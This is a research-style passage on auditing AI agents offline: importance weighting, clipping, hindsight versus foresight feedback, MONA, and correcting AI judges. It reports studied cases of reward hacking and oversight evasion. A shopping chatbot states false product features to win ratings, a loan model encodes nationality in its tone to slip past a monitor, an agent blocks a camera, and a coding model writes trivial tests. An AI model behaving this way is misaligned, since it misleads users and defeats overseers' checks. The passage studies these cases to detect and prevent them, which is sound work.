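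Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, likewise conclude from a survey of agents that offer unrequested help that accuracy on recorded data doesn't by itself predict benefit in use. A monitor can therefore be good at detecting reward hacking and still make the agent worse when its warnings trigger a correction. Vasudev and colleagues found that even interrupting only the runs that would otherwise fail would add just 4 to 8 percentage points on the question-answering benchmark. Letting the agent finish twice and keeping the better result would add about 7 to 11 points, but this requires knowing which result is better.

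### Valuing the new outcome

Coding benchmarks settle that question with tests. Shah's method requires the user to supply a score for each outcome, and Shah recommends fixed rules where possible because AI judges add their own errors. But a fixed rule can also reward the wrong outcome. In one WebShop run from the ADWM study, the buyer asked for a purple men's shirt in size x-small. The agent bought a shirt whose listing offered neither that color nor that size, and WebShop scored the purchase 0.73 out of 1. Even if an auditor re-runs the agent many times, someone still has to check whether it bought the right shirt.

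## Retrospective estimates from hospital and commercial records

Hospitals and companies record the outcomes of many of their decisions, so an auditor can use real outcomes from their logs. A payments company can also check an estimate by trying the new policy on some customers, but a hospital can't try a new treatment policy on patients until it has good reason to think the policy is safe. The estimate from old records is often the main evidence available.

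### A sepsis policy with an effective sample of two

Doctors treating sepsis repeatedly choose doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy that chooses both doses every four hours, from 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. A small language model, trained to imitate clinicians, gives each combination a probability. The policy draws eight candidates from these probabilities, and a separate model trained on patient outcomes selects one. The researchers can calculate the policy's exact probability of choosing each combination, which importance weighting requires.

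The evaluation of the policy used the records of 500 intensive-care patients held out of training. A patient who survived the hospital stay scored +1 and one who died scored −1, with a discount of 1 percent per decision. For each policy, the table gives one estimate from a fitted outcome model alone and one doubly robust estimate, which corrects the same model with importance weights.

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Outcome model alone | Effective sample (of 500) | Weight held by one patient | Step weights clipped |
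|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 | 0.2% | 0% |
| Selected policy | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 | 67% | 47% |
| Language model before training on clinicians | 0.181 | 0.308 | 2.1 | 63% | 89% |
| Policy in the style of the AI Clinician | −0.517 | 0.646 | 1.0 | Almost 100% | 18% |
| Random treatment | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 | 99% | 1% |

The selected policy beat the clinicians on both estimates, and the 95 percent interval for its doubly robust advantage ran from 0.09 to 0.30. But the effective sample size was only 1.9 patients, and by the end of treatment one patient accounted for two thirds of the weight. The interval doesn't fully reflect this problem. Pei and colleagues computed it by resampling the same 500 patients without refitting their models, so it can't account for kinds of patients or treatments missing from the data.

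The outcome model is not a reliable fallback. For the clinicians' own policy, every weight is 1, and the correction raised the estimate by 0.10. The model therefore undervalued the care patients received by almost as much as the 0.12 advantage it gave the selected policy. The two estimates also disagreed about whether the policy in the style of the AI Clinician, an earlier sepsis system, was better or worse than the clinicians' policy. For random treatment, the doubly robust estimate was −1.498, although no patient can score below −1.

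Pei and colleagues also tried their method on 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing. To improve overlap, they mixed each policy with the local clinicians' behavior until the weights were reasonably even in a validation group. The selected policy's advantage fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. After mixing, even random treatment had the same doubly robust estimate as the clinicians (0.330). These estimates rest on better coverage, but they describe the mixtures, not the original policies.

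### What clipping does to an estimate

Clipping, or capping, limits how much any record can count. With a cap of c, a weight above c becomes c. This makes the estimate steadier, but it leaves out part of the target policy's reward. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, work out the missing part:

missing reward = average of r · (1 − min(w, c) / w) under the target policy

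where r is the reward and w is the weight before clipping. The missing part is small only if the target policy earns little from the actions it takes much more often than the logging policy. A new policy is usually an attempt to earn more from exactly those actions, so clipping tends to hide improvements.

In the earlier two-option example, the premium washing machine had a weight of 9 and the new assistant's true value was 0.68. With a cap of 5, each of the 70 successes with the premium machine counts five times instead of nine, and the estimate falls to 0.40. The new assistant would then look worse than the earlier assistant, whose value was 0.52.

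Auditors commonly correct for this by dividing by the sum of the clipped weights instead of the number of records. The estimate in the example rises to 0.67, close to the truth. This works if the part of the policy's behavior lost to clipping performs about as well as the rest, but reward hacking can violate that assumption. In the example of the suspect seller, the new assistant recommended the seller's useless machine 20 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent before, so those records have a weight of 20. With a cap of 5, they make up only 6 percent of the total weight. The estimated share of satisfied buyers is then 0.56, but the true share is 0.48, down from 0.494 with the earlier assistant. The auditor would mistake the hack for an improvement despite having measured whether buyers were satisfied.

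Pei and colleagues clipped the weight of each step to between 1/20 and 20. Most of the clipping must have been at the lower end, because weights average 1 under the logging policy, so no more than about 5 percent of them can exceed 20 if the fitted clinician probabilities are right. The selected policy was therefore less than a twentieth as likely as the clinicians to give the recorded treatment in at least 42 percent of steps, and the untrained language model in at least 84 percent. Clipping raised the weights of those steps, so the patients counted for more than they should have.

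Clipping the weight at each step also doesn't stop the weights from multiplying across steps. The test patients had between nine and ten decisions on average, so a weight of 20 at every step would still give a patient a total weight in the trillions. The selected policy's estimate was not sensitive to the cap, falling only from 0.881 to 0.877 without it, but both estimates rely on the same outcome model and the same 500 patients.

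### Learned treatment policies and clinical trials

The AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London published in 2018, made this kind of evaluation prominent. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the system learned from 17,083 intensive-care patients, sorted their conditions into 750 states and suggested fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. In the validation records, mortality was lower among patients whose doses matched its suggestions. A 2020 review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care*, took this result to suggest that such dosing "exceeds by many-fold the lifetime experience of human clinicians" in improving outcomes.

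The comparison can't support that conclusion, because nobody assigned patients to receive the suggested doses, and the patients whose doses matched may have been the easier cases. Pei and colleagues also found that the importance-weighted evidence for their own policy in the style of the AI Clinician came almost entirely from one patient, though their policy is not an exact copy because it used a neural network in place of the 750 states. They cite earlier critics who argued that such results depend on how researchers define the patient group, the states and the actions.

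Later studies have made the same comparison. VentPilot, published in October 2026, recommends ventilator settings. In a group of 283 patients, those whose care resembled its recommendations had 5.0 more days without a ventilator. In a group of 1,011, they had 3.1 more. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) points out that these patients, too, had not been assigned to care guided by the system. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) likewise used only past records to evaluate a policy for steroid doses.

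The closest any of this work comes to a prospective test concerns vasopressin, a drug doctors often add when norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, isn't enough. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the reinforcement-learning study OVISS favored starting vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 in practice. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, urges caution because the estimated reduction in deaths was larger than expected from earlier trials, which had found at most a small effect (relative risk of death 0.95, interval 0.87 to 1.04).

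A randomized trial can test whether starting vasopressin earlier helps in general. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate between an early threshold of 0.1 and a late one of 0.4. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (November 2026) reported that earlier use of vasopressin does not lower mortality in septic shock. This is evidence against a large general benefit from earlier treatment. It doesn't settle whether the OVISS policy would help, because that policy adjusts the timing to each patient and no patient in these studies was treated under it.

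### Offline estimates compared with live tests

An A/B test randomly assigns users to a company's current system or a new one. Gilotte and colleagues used 39 such tests at Criteo, an advertising company, to check estimates made from logs. The tests covered hundreds of billions of product recommendations, and the outcome was a measure based on clicks. For each test, the researchers estimated how much the new system would change the outcome, using only the records of users who saw the current one. They then compared the estimate with the difference in the live test.

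All four estimators capped the weights at 100. The first did not correct for the missing reward, and the other three corrected for it at increasingly fine levels.

| Correction for capping | Correlation with live results | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | 64% |
| One correction for all records | 0.24 | 33% |
| Separate corrections for groups with similar expected rewards | 0.36 | 28% |
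| Separate correction for each display | 0.49 | 16% |

Finer corrections helped because clipping often affects some customers more than others. In an example from the paper, registered customers are 10 percent of all customers and earn the company 10 units each under the old system, while everyone else earns it 1. The new system raises the registered customers' figure to 12, so the average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. If clipping removes 30 percent of the new system's behavior toward registered customers and none of its behavior toward the rest, a single correction gives about 1.8, which makes the new system appear worse than the old one. Correcting each group separately gives 2.1, the true average.

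Even the best estimator was only moderately accurate. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.49 with the live results, so they accounted for about a quarter of the variation in those results, although noise in the live tests also lowers this figure. Its precision was 56 percent, so almost half of the improvements it predicted did not appear in the live tests.

*Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) reports closer agreement at a payment processing company. The company's system adjusts how a payment request is sent, for example by changing the transaction's metadata, to make the customer's bank more likely to authorize it. Egg compared estimates with live results from A/B tests over a year. Estimates from importance weighting, with or without normalization, had a correlation above 0.8 with the live results in every week. Estimates from the fitted outcome model had a negative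 correlation, and those from the doubly robust estimator, which used that model, had a correlation near zero.

A poor outcome model may explain the doubly robust result. The method should be correct on average when the logging probabilities are right, but a poor outcome model can still add noise, and the differences between payment policies may be small. Egg suggests that the model may have been misspecified and calls for further investigation. The correlations don't rule out bias, since estimates that are always too high by the same amount can correlate perfectly with the truth. Egg also doesn't state how many tests each weekly figure includes.

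A smaller study, *Off-Policy Evaluation and Counterfactual Methods in Dynamic Auction Environments* (2025), estimated how two new payment policies would compare with each other, using two A/B tests that had each compared one of them with the same existing policy. The estimates matched the direction of the difference found in a third live test, but three tests are too few to show how often that would happen.

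Egg recommends such estimates for choosing which candidates to test live, as do Gilotte and colleagues. They consider it worse to discard a good candidate than to keep a bad one, because the live test will catch the bad one. For an auditor looking for harmful behavior, wrongly clearing a harmful policy is the worse error, because the harm continues if no further test follows. A method tuned to keep promising candidates may therefore be too lenient for an audit.

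### Why payments are easier to evaluate than intensive care

Adyen's system makes one decision per payment and soon learns whether the bank authorized it. If a company chooses evenly at random among ten options for a million payments, a policy that always picks the same option for a given kind of payment will match the company's choice on about 100,000 of them. Each match has the same weight, 10, so the effective sample is about 100,000. If each case required ten such decisions in a row, only one case in ten billion would match throughout. Egg found that most of the variance in the weighted estimates disappeared at about a million transactions, far more cases than a sepsis study can collect.

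A company can also record the exact probability of each choice, whereas researchers have to estimate how likely a doctor was to give a treatment. Small errors in those estimates multiply over a hospital stay. Pei and colleagues modeled the clinicians with one network, then trained a second network of the same design to imitate them and made its choices somewhat more concentrated. Only 0.2 percent of the second network's step weights needed clipping, but its effective sample size was 2.5 out of 500 patients.

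Deliberate randomization ensures that every option is tried and prevents confounding. Adyen's system usually takes the action it predicts will work best, so the alternatives have no chance of being chosen. Egg therefore used the small share of payments for which the system had explored at random. Hospitals can randomize much less because some of the options could kill a patient.

Logged probabilities and single-step decisions are not always enough for a reliable estimate. Criteo had both, but each action was a ranked list of products, and there are about nine billion ways to choose and order five products out of 100. In one of Criteo's tests, the variance was acceptable only when the importance weights were capped below 100, but guaranteeing low bias required a cap above 10²³.

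When a live test is possible, it can be combined with off-policy estimation. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) uses importance weights within the test, so that records from one group also help estimate the other group's results when the two policies often make the same choices. If the policies have no useful overlap, the method reduces to the ordinary comparison of averages.

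### When people adapt to the policy

All of these estimates assume that the new policy would face the same kinds of cases as the old one. This assumption can fail when people know how a policy makes decisions and have a reason to influence those decisions. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose customers pay off debt or increase their savings to qualify for a loan. A different lending rule would lead them to make different changes, so the bank can't evaluate that rule on the applications it received under the old one.

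More records don't solve this problem. Two applicants may submit identical figures even though one always had low debt and the other paid off a large amount to qualify. Under a new rule that ignores debt, the second would have applied with different figures, but the bank can't tell the two apart if it sees only the final applications.

Vo and colleagues propose that the bank first record an applicant's original figures. If it rejects the application, it offers at least two possible changes and states the chance of approval after each. The applicant then picks the option with the highest value of

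chance of approval − α · size of the change

where α measures how costly the applicant finds it to change. Suppose an applicant has a 20 percent chance now, 80 percent after a change of size 1, and 95 percent after a change of size 2. An applicant who picks the smaller change must have an α between 0.15 and 0.6. By observing many such choices, the bank can estimate how α varies among applicants and predict how they would respond to a new rule. It then combines these predictions with a doubly robust estimate of the profit from each loan.

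The method needs strong assumptions. The bank must know how to measure the size of a change, α must follow a log-normal distribution among people with the same original figures, and applicants must consider only the changes the bank suggests. The model also treats two applicants with the same final figures as equally good risks on average, whatever their original figures were. That is reasonable if paying off debt makes someone more likely to repay a loan, but wrong if an applicant borrows from a relative for a week to make a bank balance look larger.

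The purchasing assistant could face the same problem with sellers. If a new version favors machines with low running costs, sellers may advertise lower figures without improving the machines. Logs from the earlier version wouldn't contain those listings. A short A/B test might miss the change too, because sellers have little reason to rewrite their listings for the few buyers who see the new version.

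### When the recorded outcome is the proxy

Agreement between offline estimates and A/B tests shows only that the offline methods can predict a recorded outcome. At Criteo, that outcome was clicks. If a new system attracted clicks by showing misleading offers, it would score well in both an accurate offline estimate and the live test. At Adyen, the outcome was the bank's authorization. A policy that changed a transaction's metadata in a way that happened to hide signs of fraud would also raise the authorization rate, and the losses might appear only weeks later. Neither study reports such a case, but their methods could not have detected one without a different outcome measure.

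The score in the sepsis study measures survival, which is much closer to what patients and doctors care about, but it is still a proxy. A patient who leaves the hospital alive and dies a week later counts as a success. Because of the discount, delaying a death from the tenth decision to the twentieth would raise that patient's score from −0.91 to −0.83, even if the extra time brought only more suffering.

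An auditor can use old records to reject candidates that do poorly on the recorded outcome, if those candidates stay close enough to current practice for the records to cover them. A good result doesn't rule out reward hacking, even if a live test confirms the result.

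## How accurately people and AI judges value actions not taken

When the recorded outcome is only a proxy, developers and auditors must ask people or AI models to judge how good the agent's choices were and how good the alternatives would have been. Human and AI judges both make mistakes, and training can make them worse, because an agent rewarded for good ratings learns whatever persuades the rater.

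### Ratings given before the outcome is known

A buyer who rates an assistant's advice right after the conversation has to predict how the purchase will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that the assistant can distort this rating because it supplies much of the information behind the prediction. They call such a judgment foresight and compare it with hindsight, where the evaluator sees an outcome before giving feedback. In simplified form,

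foresight value = Σₛ b(s|c) · U(s, d)

hindsight value = Σₛ P(s) · U(s, d)

Here, s is a possible state of the world, such as the machine being reliable or unreliable, d is the buyer's decision, and U is how well that decision turns out. The evaluator's belief after conversation c is b(s|c), while P(s) comes from a simulator that has not seen the conversation. An assistant can raise the foresight value by making false claims that change b. Those claims can't change P, so the assistant can raise the hindsight value only by leading the buyer to a decision that turns out well in the simulator.

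Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers. The chatbot saw a table of three products' features and prices. The shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could not see the features. A larger language model played the shopper, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two conversations. The true utility was 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if the product failed the requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

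The table shows results for one small model, Llama-2-7b. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Shopper's rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight from a large simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight from a small simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings earned almost perfect ratings, but its shoppers would have been better off buying nothing. At least 71 percent of them must have bought a product that failed their requirement, because no other result scores below 0. In one example, a chatbot trained this way told a shopper that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on immediate ratings also hurt performance outside shopping. On a test of recognizing invented facts, a similar model, Llama-3-8b, answered 57 percent of questions correctly before either kind of training, 50 percent after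 training on immediate ratings, and 58 percent after hindsight training.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8b with 200 people, half of whom used each version. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

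| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An auditor who compared only the immediate ratings would have found no meaningful difference between the two chatbots. People who gave the chatbot trained with hindsight higher immediate ratings also tended to have higher true utility, but the researchers found no significant relation for the other chatbot. Immediate ratings can therefore be informative about one agent but useless for another that has learned to please raters.

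The experiment used only ten shopping scenarios, and the chatbots' replies were written in advance, so participants in the same scenario and group judged the same answers. The researchers also assigned each requirement, which made the true utility easy to determine. A real buyer may have several requirements, some of them vague.

### How accurate a simulator has to be

Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes help even if the simulator is imperfect, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the buyer. The result for the small simulator supports this, since training with that simulator still produced a positive true utility even though it was less accurate than the large one.

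But the argument doesn't cover every kind of error. In the earlier example of misleading ratings, users favored the premium washing machine, although it was a good purchase for only 30 percent of buyers, compared with 50 percent for the basic one. If a simulator estimates 45 percent for the premium machine, it is inaccurate but still ranks the basic one higher. If it estimates 60 percent, it ranks the premium machine higher, and training will teach the assistant to recommend that machine. The assistant's statements can't cause such an error, but the assistant can learn to choose products that the simulator overrates.

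The simulator therefore has to be accurate enough to rank the available actions correctly, including unusual ones that training might discover. The experiments were an easy case because a product either met a stated requirement or didn't. They did not test a simulator that consistently overrated certain products.

The accompanying theorem is about a different limitation, which is that evaluators see only the first N steps of what follows. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the difference in value between two policies that the evaluator can miss is at most

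γᴺ⁺¹ · (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If the steps are months, γ is 0.9, and monthly rewards run from 0 to 1, the discounted total can't exceed 10. A judge who sees 12 months could miss a difference of up to 2.5, compared with 0.2 for a judge who sees 36 months. A washing machine that tends to break in its third year could look fine in a one-year simulation.

### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

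Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, recommend nearly the opposite of hindsight feedback. They are concerned with multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses one step to set up an undeserved reward at a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose each action by

reward for this action + expected rewards for all later actions

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), replaces this with

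reward for this action + overseer's approval of this action

The approval is the overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if their steps look useful to the overseer. Training doesn't reward the agent for preparing a later hack, because later rewards don't count toward the earlier action.

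Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods. In one, a language model wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. This model earned a higher measured reward than the MONA model, but its code did worse on good tests the researchers had withheld.

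In the loan task, a model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers designed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in its tone, for example by describing identical finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor hardly ever penalized this model, but changing only the nationality changed its decisions. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

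The remaining task used a small grid where an agent earned reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the task once it detected a box going in. Agents trained to plan far ahead blocked the camera with one box so they could earn reward for both, while the MONA agent pushed in a single box as intended. Adding random errors to the overseer's predictions made good performance harder. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a planning horizon long enough for the agent to do the task and too short for it to learn the hack.

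These demonstrations are small. The two language-model tasks had only two steps each, and in the programming task, the researchers left room for improvement by telling the model that it was a bad programmer. MONA also prevents an agent from learning excellent strategies that its overseers fail to appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues, writing in early 2025, don't recommend it for the systems of that time. They present it as preparation for agents whose plans people can't evaluate.

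### When each kind of feedback can be gamed

Farquhar and colleagues respond to the hindsight proposal. In a further loan experiment, they based approval on outcomes by having a fixed copy of the model finish each task and rewarding the first step according to the resulting decision. Hacking returned, and the trained model again conveyed nationality through its tone. The fixed copy responded to that tone without being trained to.

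That experiment shows a risk of outcome-based feedback, but its outcome score was flawed. The score rewarded decisions that matched the biased data and did not reflect the rule against using nationality. In the shopping study, the simulated outcome was close to what shoppers wanted. Hindsight feedback is therefore riskiest when the outcome measure omits something the overseers care about and the agent has several steps in which to exploit the omission.

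Evaluation based on foresight is vulnerable when overseers predict badly, as they did in the shopping study. MONA doesn't solve this problem. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it can't prevent single-step hacks, such as flattering a user or writing code that returns the expected test answers. The agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever approves its current action. The researchers would handle these cases with other methods, such as tools that help people evaluate difficult answers, and argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones.

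| Feedback | When an agent can game it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | The rater believes false claims about what will happen | The assistant invents a low running cost |
| Simulated or observed outcome | The outcome measure misses a harm, or the simulator predicts it wrongly | The assistant recommends a machine that breaks after the simulation ends |
| Approval of each step without outcomes | A harmful step looks useful in advance | The assistant searches only sponsored listings and describes this as saving time |

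The two proposals conflict less for an auditor than for a developer. A developer who trains on outcomes teaches the agent to exploit any flaw in how those outcomes are measured. An auditor can show outcomes to a panel of judges after training without teaching the agent anything, as long as the developer doesn't later train on the panel's verdicts. The verdicts can still be wrong if the outcomes the panel sees are inaccurate or incomplete.

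### Adding expert guesses to a log

Experts can also help by predicting the results of actions missing from a log. For example, a doctor could estimate how a past patient would have responded to a different dose. Researchers call such a prediction a counterfactual annotation.

Tang and Wiens (2023) show in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* that even perfectly accurate annotations can bias an estimate if the auditor adds them to the log as extra records. Suppose half of all buyers are satisfied with any washing machine and the other half with none, so every policy has a value of 0.5. The log contains one buyer of each kind, and both bought machine A. An expert correctly adds that the satisfied buyer would also have liked machine B. The log now has three records, two of them from the satisfied buyer, and importance weighting gives the new policy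 being evaluated a value of 2/3.

Tang and Wiens avoid this by making each original record share its weight with its annotations. If every untried action has an annotation and all actions share the weight equally, a record for a single decision contributes

π(a|x) · r + Σ π(a′|x) · g(a′)

where r is the observed reward for the logged action a, the sum covers every other action a′, and g(a′) is the expert's guess. Each buyer then counts once, however many guesses the expert makes.

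In longer tasks, a guess at the value of an untried action must cover everything that would follow if the target policy took over afterward. Doctors are more likely to imagine their usual care continuing. Tang and Wiens tested both kinds of guess in a sepsis simulator, using logs of 1,000 patients each.

| Use of annotations | Root mean squared error | Effective sample size | Rank correlation with true values |
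|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 77 | 0.60 |
| Added as extra records | 0.128 | 207 | 0.09 |
| Shared weight, guesses about the target policy | 0.013 | 994 | 0.995 |
| Shared weight, guesses about the logging policy | 0.070 | 994 | 0.96 |
| Shared weight, same guesses after correction | 0.028 | 994 | 0.98 |

The correction in the last row used a model fitted to the log to estimate how the two policies' results would differ. The effective sample size did not reflect these errors. It rose when extra records made the estimates worse, and it was 994 whether the guesses described the right policy or the wrong one.

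### Why bad guesses do less damage in the outcome model

In *CANDOR*, Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024) examine how wrong guesses about the rewards of actions not taken affect the doubly robust estimator, which combines an outcome model's predictions with a weighted correction from logged rewards. An auditor can use the guesses to fit the outcome model, include them in the correction, or do both. Biased guesses bias the estimate whenever they enter the correction. If they are used only to fit the outcome model, the estimate is still right on average, provided that the auditor knows the importance weights and the log contains every action the target policy might take.

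In the earlier two-option example, the log had 900 records with the basic machine and 100 with the premium one. The premium machine succeeded 70 percent of the time, and the new assistant's true value was 0.68. Suppose experts annotate every record with a guess about how the other machine would have done. They are right about the basic machine but believe the premium one succeeds 90 percent of the time.

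If the guesses share the records' weight, the estimate is 0.84. Plain importance weighting, which ignores the guesses, would be better because it is right on average and has a standard error of about 0.07. The guesses make the estimate worse here because there are nine guesses about the premium machine for every real outcome.

The auditor could instead use the guesses only to fit the outcome model. The model then averages 100 real outcomes with 900 guesses and predicts a success rate of 0.88 for the premium machine. Used alone, it would also give an estimate of 0.84. But the correction compares the model's prediction with the 100 real outcomes, each with a weight of 9. The prediction is too high by 0.18 on average, so the correction lowers the estimate by 0.16, back to 0.68. The bad guesses still reduce precision slightly, raising the standard error from about 0.041 to 0.044.

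This protection disappears where the auditor most needs the guesses. If the log contained no premium recommendations, the auditor would have no real outcomes with which to correct the guesses. The estimate would be 0.86, and the auditor could not detect the error from the log.

In simulations of a fitness app and of sepsis treatment, Mandyam and colleagues found, as expected, that consistent bias in the guesses did much more damage than random noise, and that using the guesses only in the outcome model was the most robust choice. They also used hospital records to evaluate a policy for giving potassium, with OpenAI's o1 model guessing each patient's potassium level after a different dose. With 100 guesses, using them only in the outcome model gave the lowest error of all the methods tested. Adding the guesses to plain importance weighting gave the highest error, which suggests that they were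 not very accurate.

The annotations in both studies came from simulators or a language model, not from clinicians. The results therefore show how to limit the damage from bad annotations, but not how accurate clinicians' annotations would be.

### Correcting an AI judge with trusted labels

AI judges can score thousands of answers cheaply, but using a stronger judge or taking more votes doesn't eliminate their errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3-1.7B changed 32 percent of its verdicts when two answers swapped places. MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger judge, changed 14.7 percent. Taking the majority of five votes raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent, because the votes tended to share the same errors.

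An auditor can instead measure a judge's errors on a small set of answers with trusted labels and correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula from medical testing:

corrected share of good answers = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of answers that the judge approves, q₁ is the probability that it approves a good answer, and q₀ is the probability that it rejects a bad one. The formula requires q₀ + q₁ to exceed 1, so the judge has to do better than guessing.

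Suppose a judge approves 90 percent of good recommendations and rejects 70 percent of bad ones. If it approves 60 percent of an assistant's recommendations, the corrected share of good recommendations is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, or 50 percent. Without the correction, the judge's errors would also make two assistants look more alike than they are. Assistants with 40 and 60 percent good recommendations would get approval rates of 54 and 66 percent.

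The correction adds uncertainty because the auditor has to estimate q₀ and q₁. With 200 trusted labels, half for good recommendations and half for bad ones, the 95 percent interval in this example runs from about 41 to 59 percent, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of recommendations. An interval ten percentage points wide would take about 640 labels. The interval widens as the judge's scores get closer to random guesses, because the formula divides by a smaller number.

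Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the share of good answers changes, as long as q₀ and q₁ stay the same. Reward hacking can violate this condition, because training against a judge may teach an agent to produce the bad answers that the judge tends to approve. Suppose only 40 percent of a new assistant's recommendations are good, and the judge now rejects only 40 percent of the bad ones. The judge then approves 72 percent of all recommendations. An auditor who uses the old values of q₀ and q₁ would correct this to 70 percent, far above the true share of 40 percent.

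An AI judge can also distort comparisons between models if it misjudges them by different amounts. In tests on law and engineering questions, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that applying the same correction to two models could greatly exaggerate the difference between them. Some uncorrected comparisons were accurate, but only because the judge happened to misjudge both models by about the same amount.

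### Checking the correction on a new policy

The calibration check by Landesberg and Narayan, described earlier, addresses this problem. Their method, Causal Judge Evaluation, fits a function f that converts a cheap judge's score S into a prediction of an expensive judge's score Y. A higher cheap score never lowers the prediction, except that f can also adjust for the length of the answer. The auditor averages f(S) over new answers from the target policy, then tests on a sample of them whether the average of Y − f(S) is zero. The test works because

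true value − estimate = average of (Y − f(S)) under the target policy

where "true" means according to the expensive judge. The cheap judge in the experiment was GPT-4.1 nano.

Calibration improved the estimated values much more than the rankings. Raw scores from the cheap judge put 91 percent of policy pairs in the right order, and calibration with an adjustment for length raised this to 94 percent. The typical error in a policy's estimated value fell from 0.083 to 0.026. In 50 runs, the 95 percent intervals based on raw scores never contained the true value, while intervals that accounted for uncertainty in the calibration contained it about 95 percent of the time. With expensive scores for only 5 percent of the prompts (about 250), the method ordered 99 percent of pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of using the expensive judge for every prompt.

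The check caught the large overestimate for the deliberately unhelpful policy, but it could easily miss a smaller error. If the differences between Y and f(S) have a standard deviation of 0.2, a test with 50 labels will usually detect an average error of 0.08 or more, and a test with 200 labels will usually detect one of 0.04 or more. The test can also miss errors that cancel out, such as overrating harmful recommendations while underrating harmless ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing separately within ranges of the judge's score when such errors matter.

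Causal Judge Evaluation also compares its method with the formula used by Lee and colleagues, using 9,999 pairs of answers ranked by users. The method's typical error was 0.004, compared with 0.061 for the formula, partly because the formula reduces each score to a yes or no. But the formula was more reliable when the labeled sample was unrepresentative. In the full set, answer A won about 51 percent of the comparisons. When A won only 30 percent of those in the labeled sample, the method underestimated A's overall share by 0.14, while the formula stayed within 0.01. An auditor who can't choose which answers get trusted labels may therefore prefer the formula.

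### How many labels a judge can save

If the correction doesn't carry over, the auditor can collect trusted labels for the new policy and use them directly:

estimate = average judge score on all answers + average of (trusted label − judge score) on labeled answers

The average judge score for the assistant that fooled the judge is 0.72. In a typical labeled sample, the trusted labels average 0.40, which is 0.32 lower. Subtracting this difference from the average judge score gives an estimate of 0.40. The estimate is correct on average no matter how biased the judge is, but a poor judge does little to reduce the number of labels needed.

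Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculate the saving. They combine this estimate with the plain average of the trusted labels in the best proportion. If judge scores are unlimited, each trusted label is then worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the trusted labels. In the example where the judge approved 90 percent of good recommendations and rejected 70 percent of bad ones, with half of them good, 100 labels would be worth 160. For the assistant that fooled the judge, they would be worth only 112, so the judge helps least with the agent that most needs auditing.

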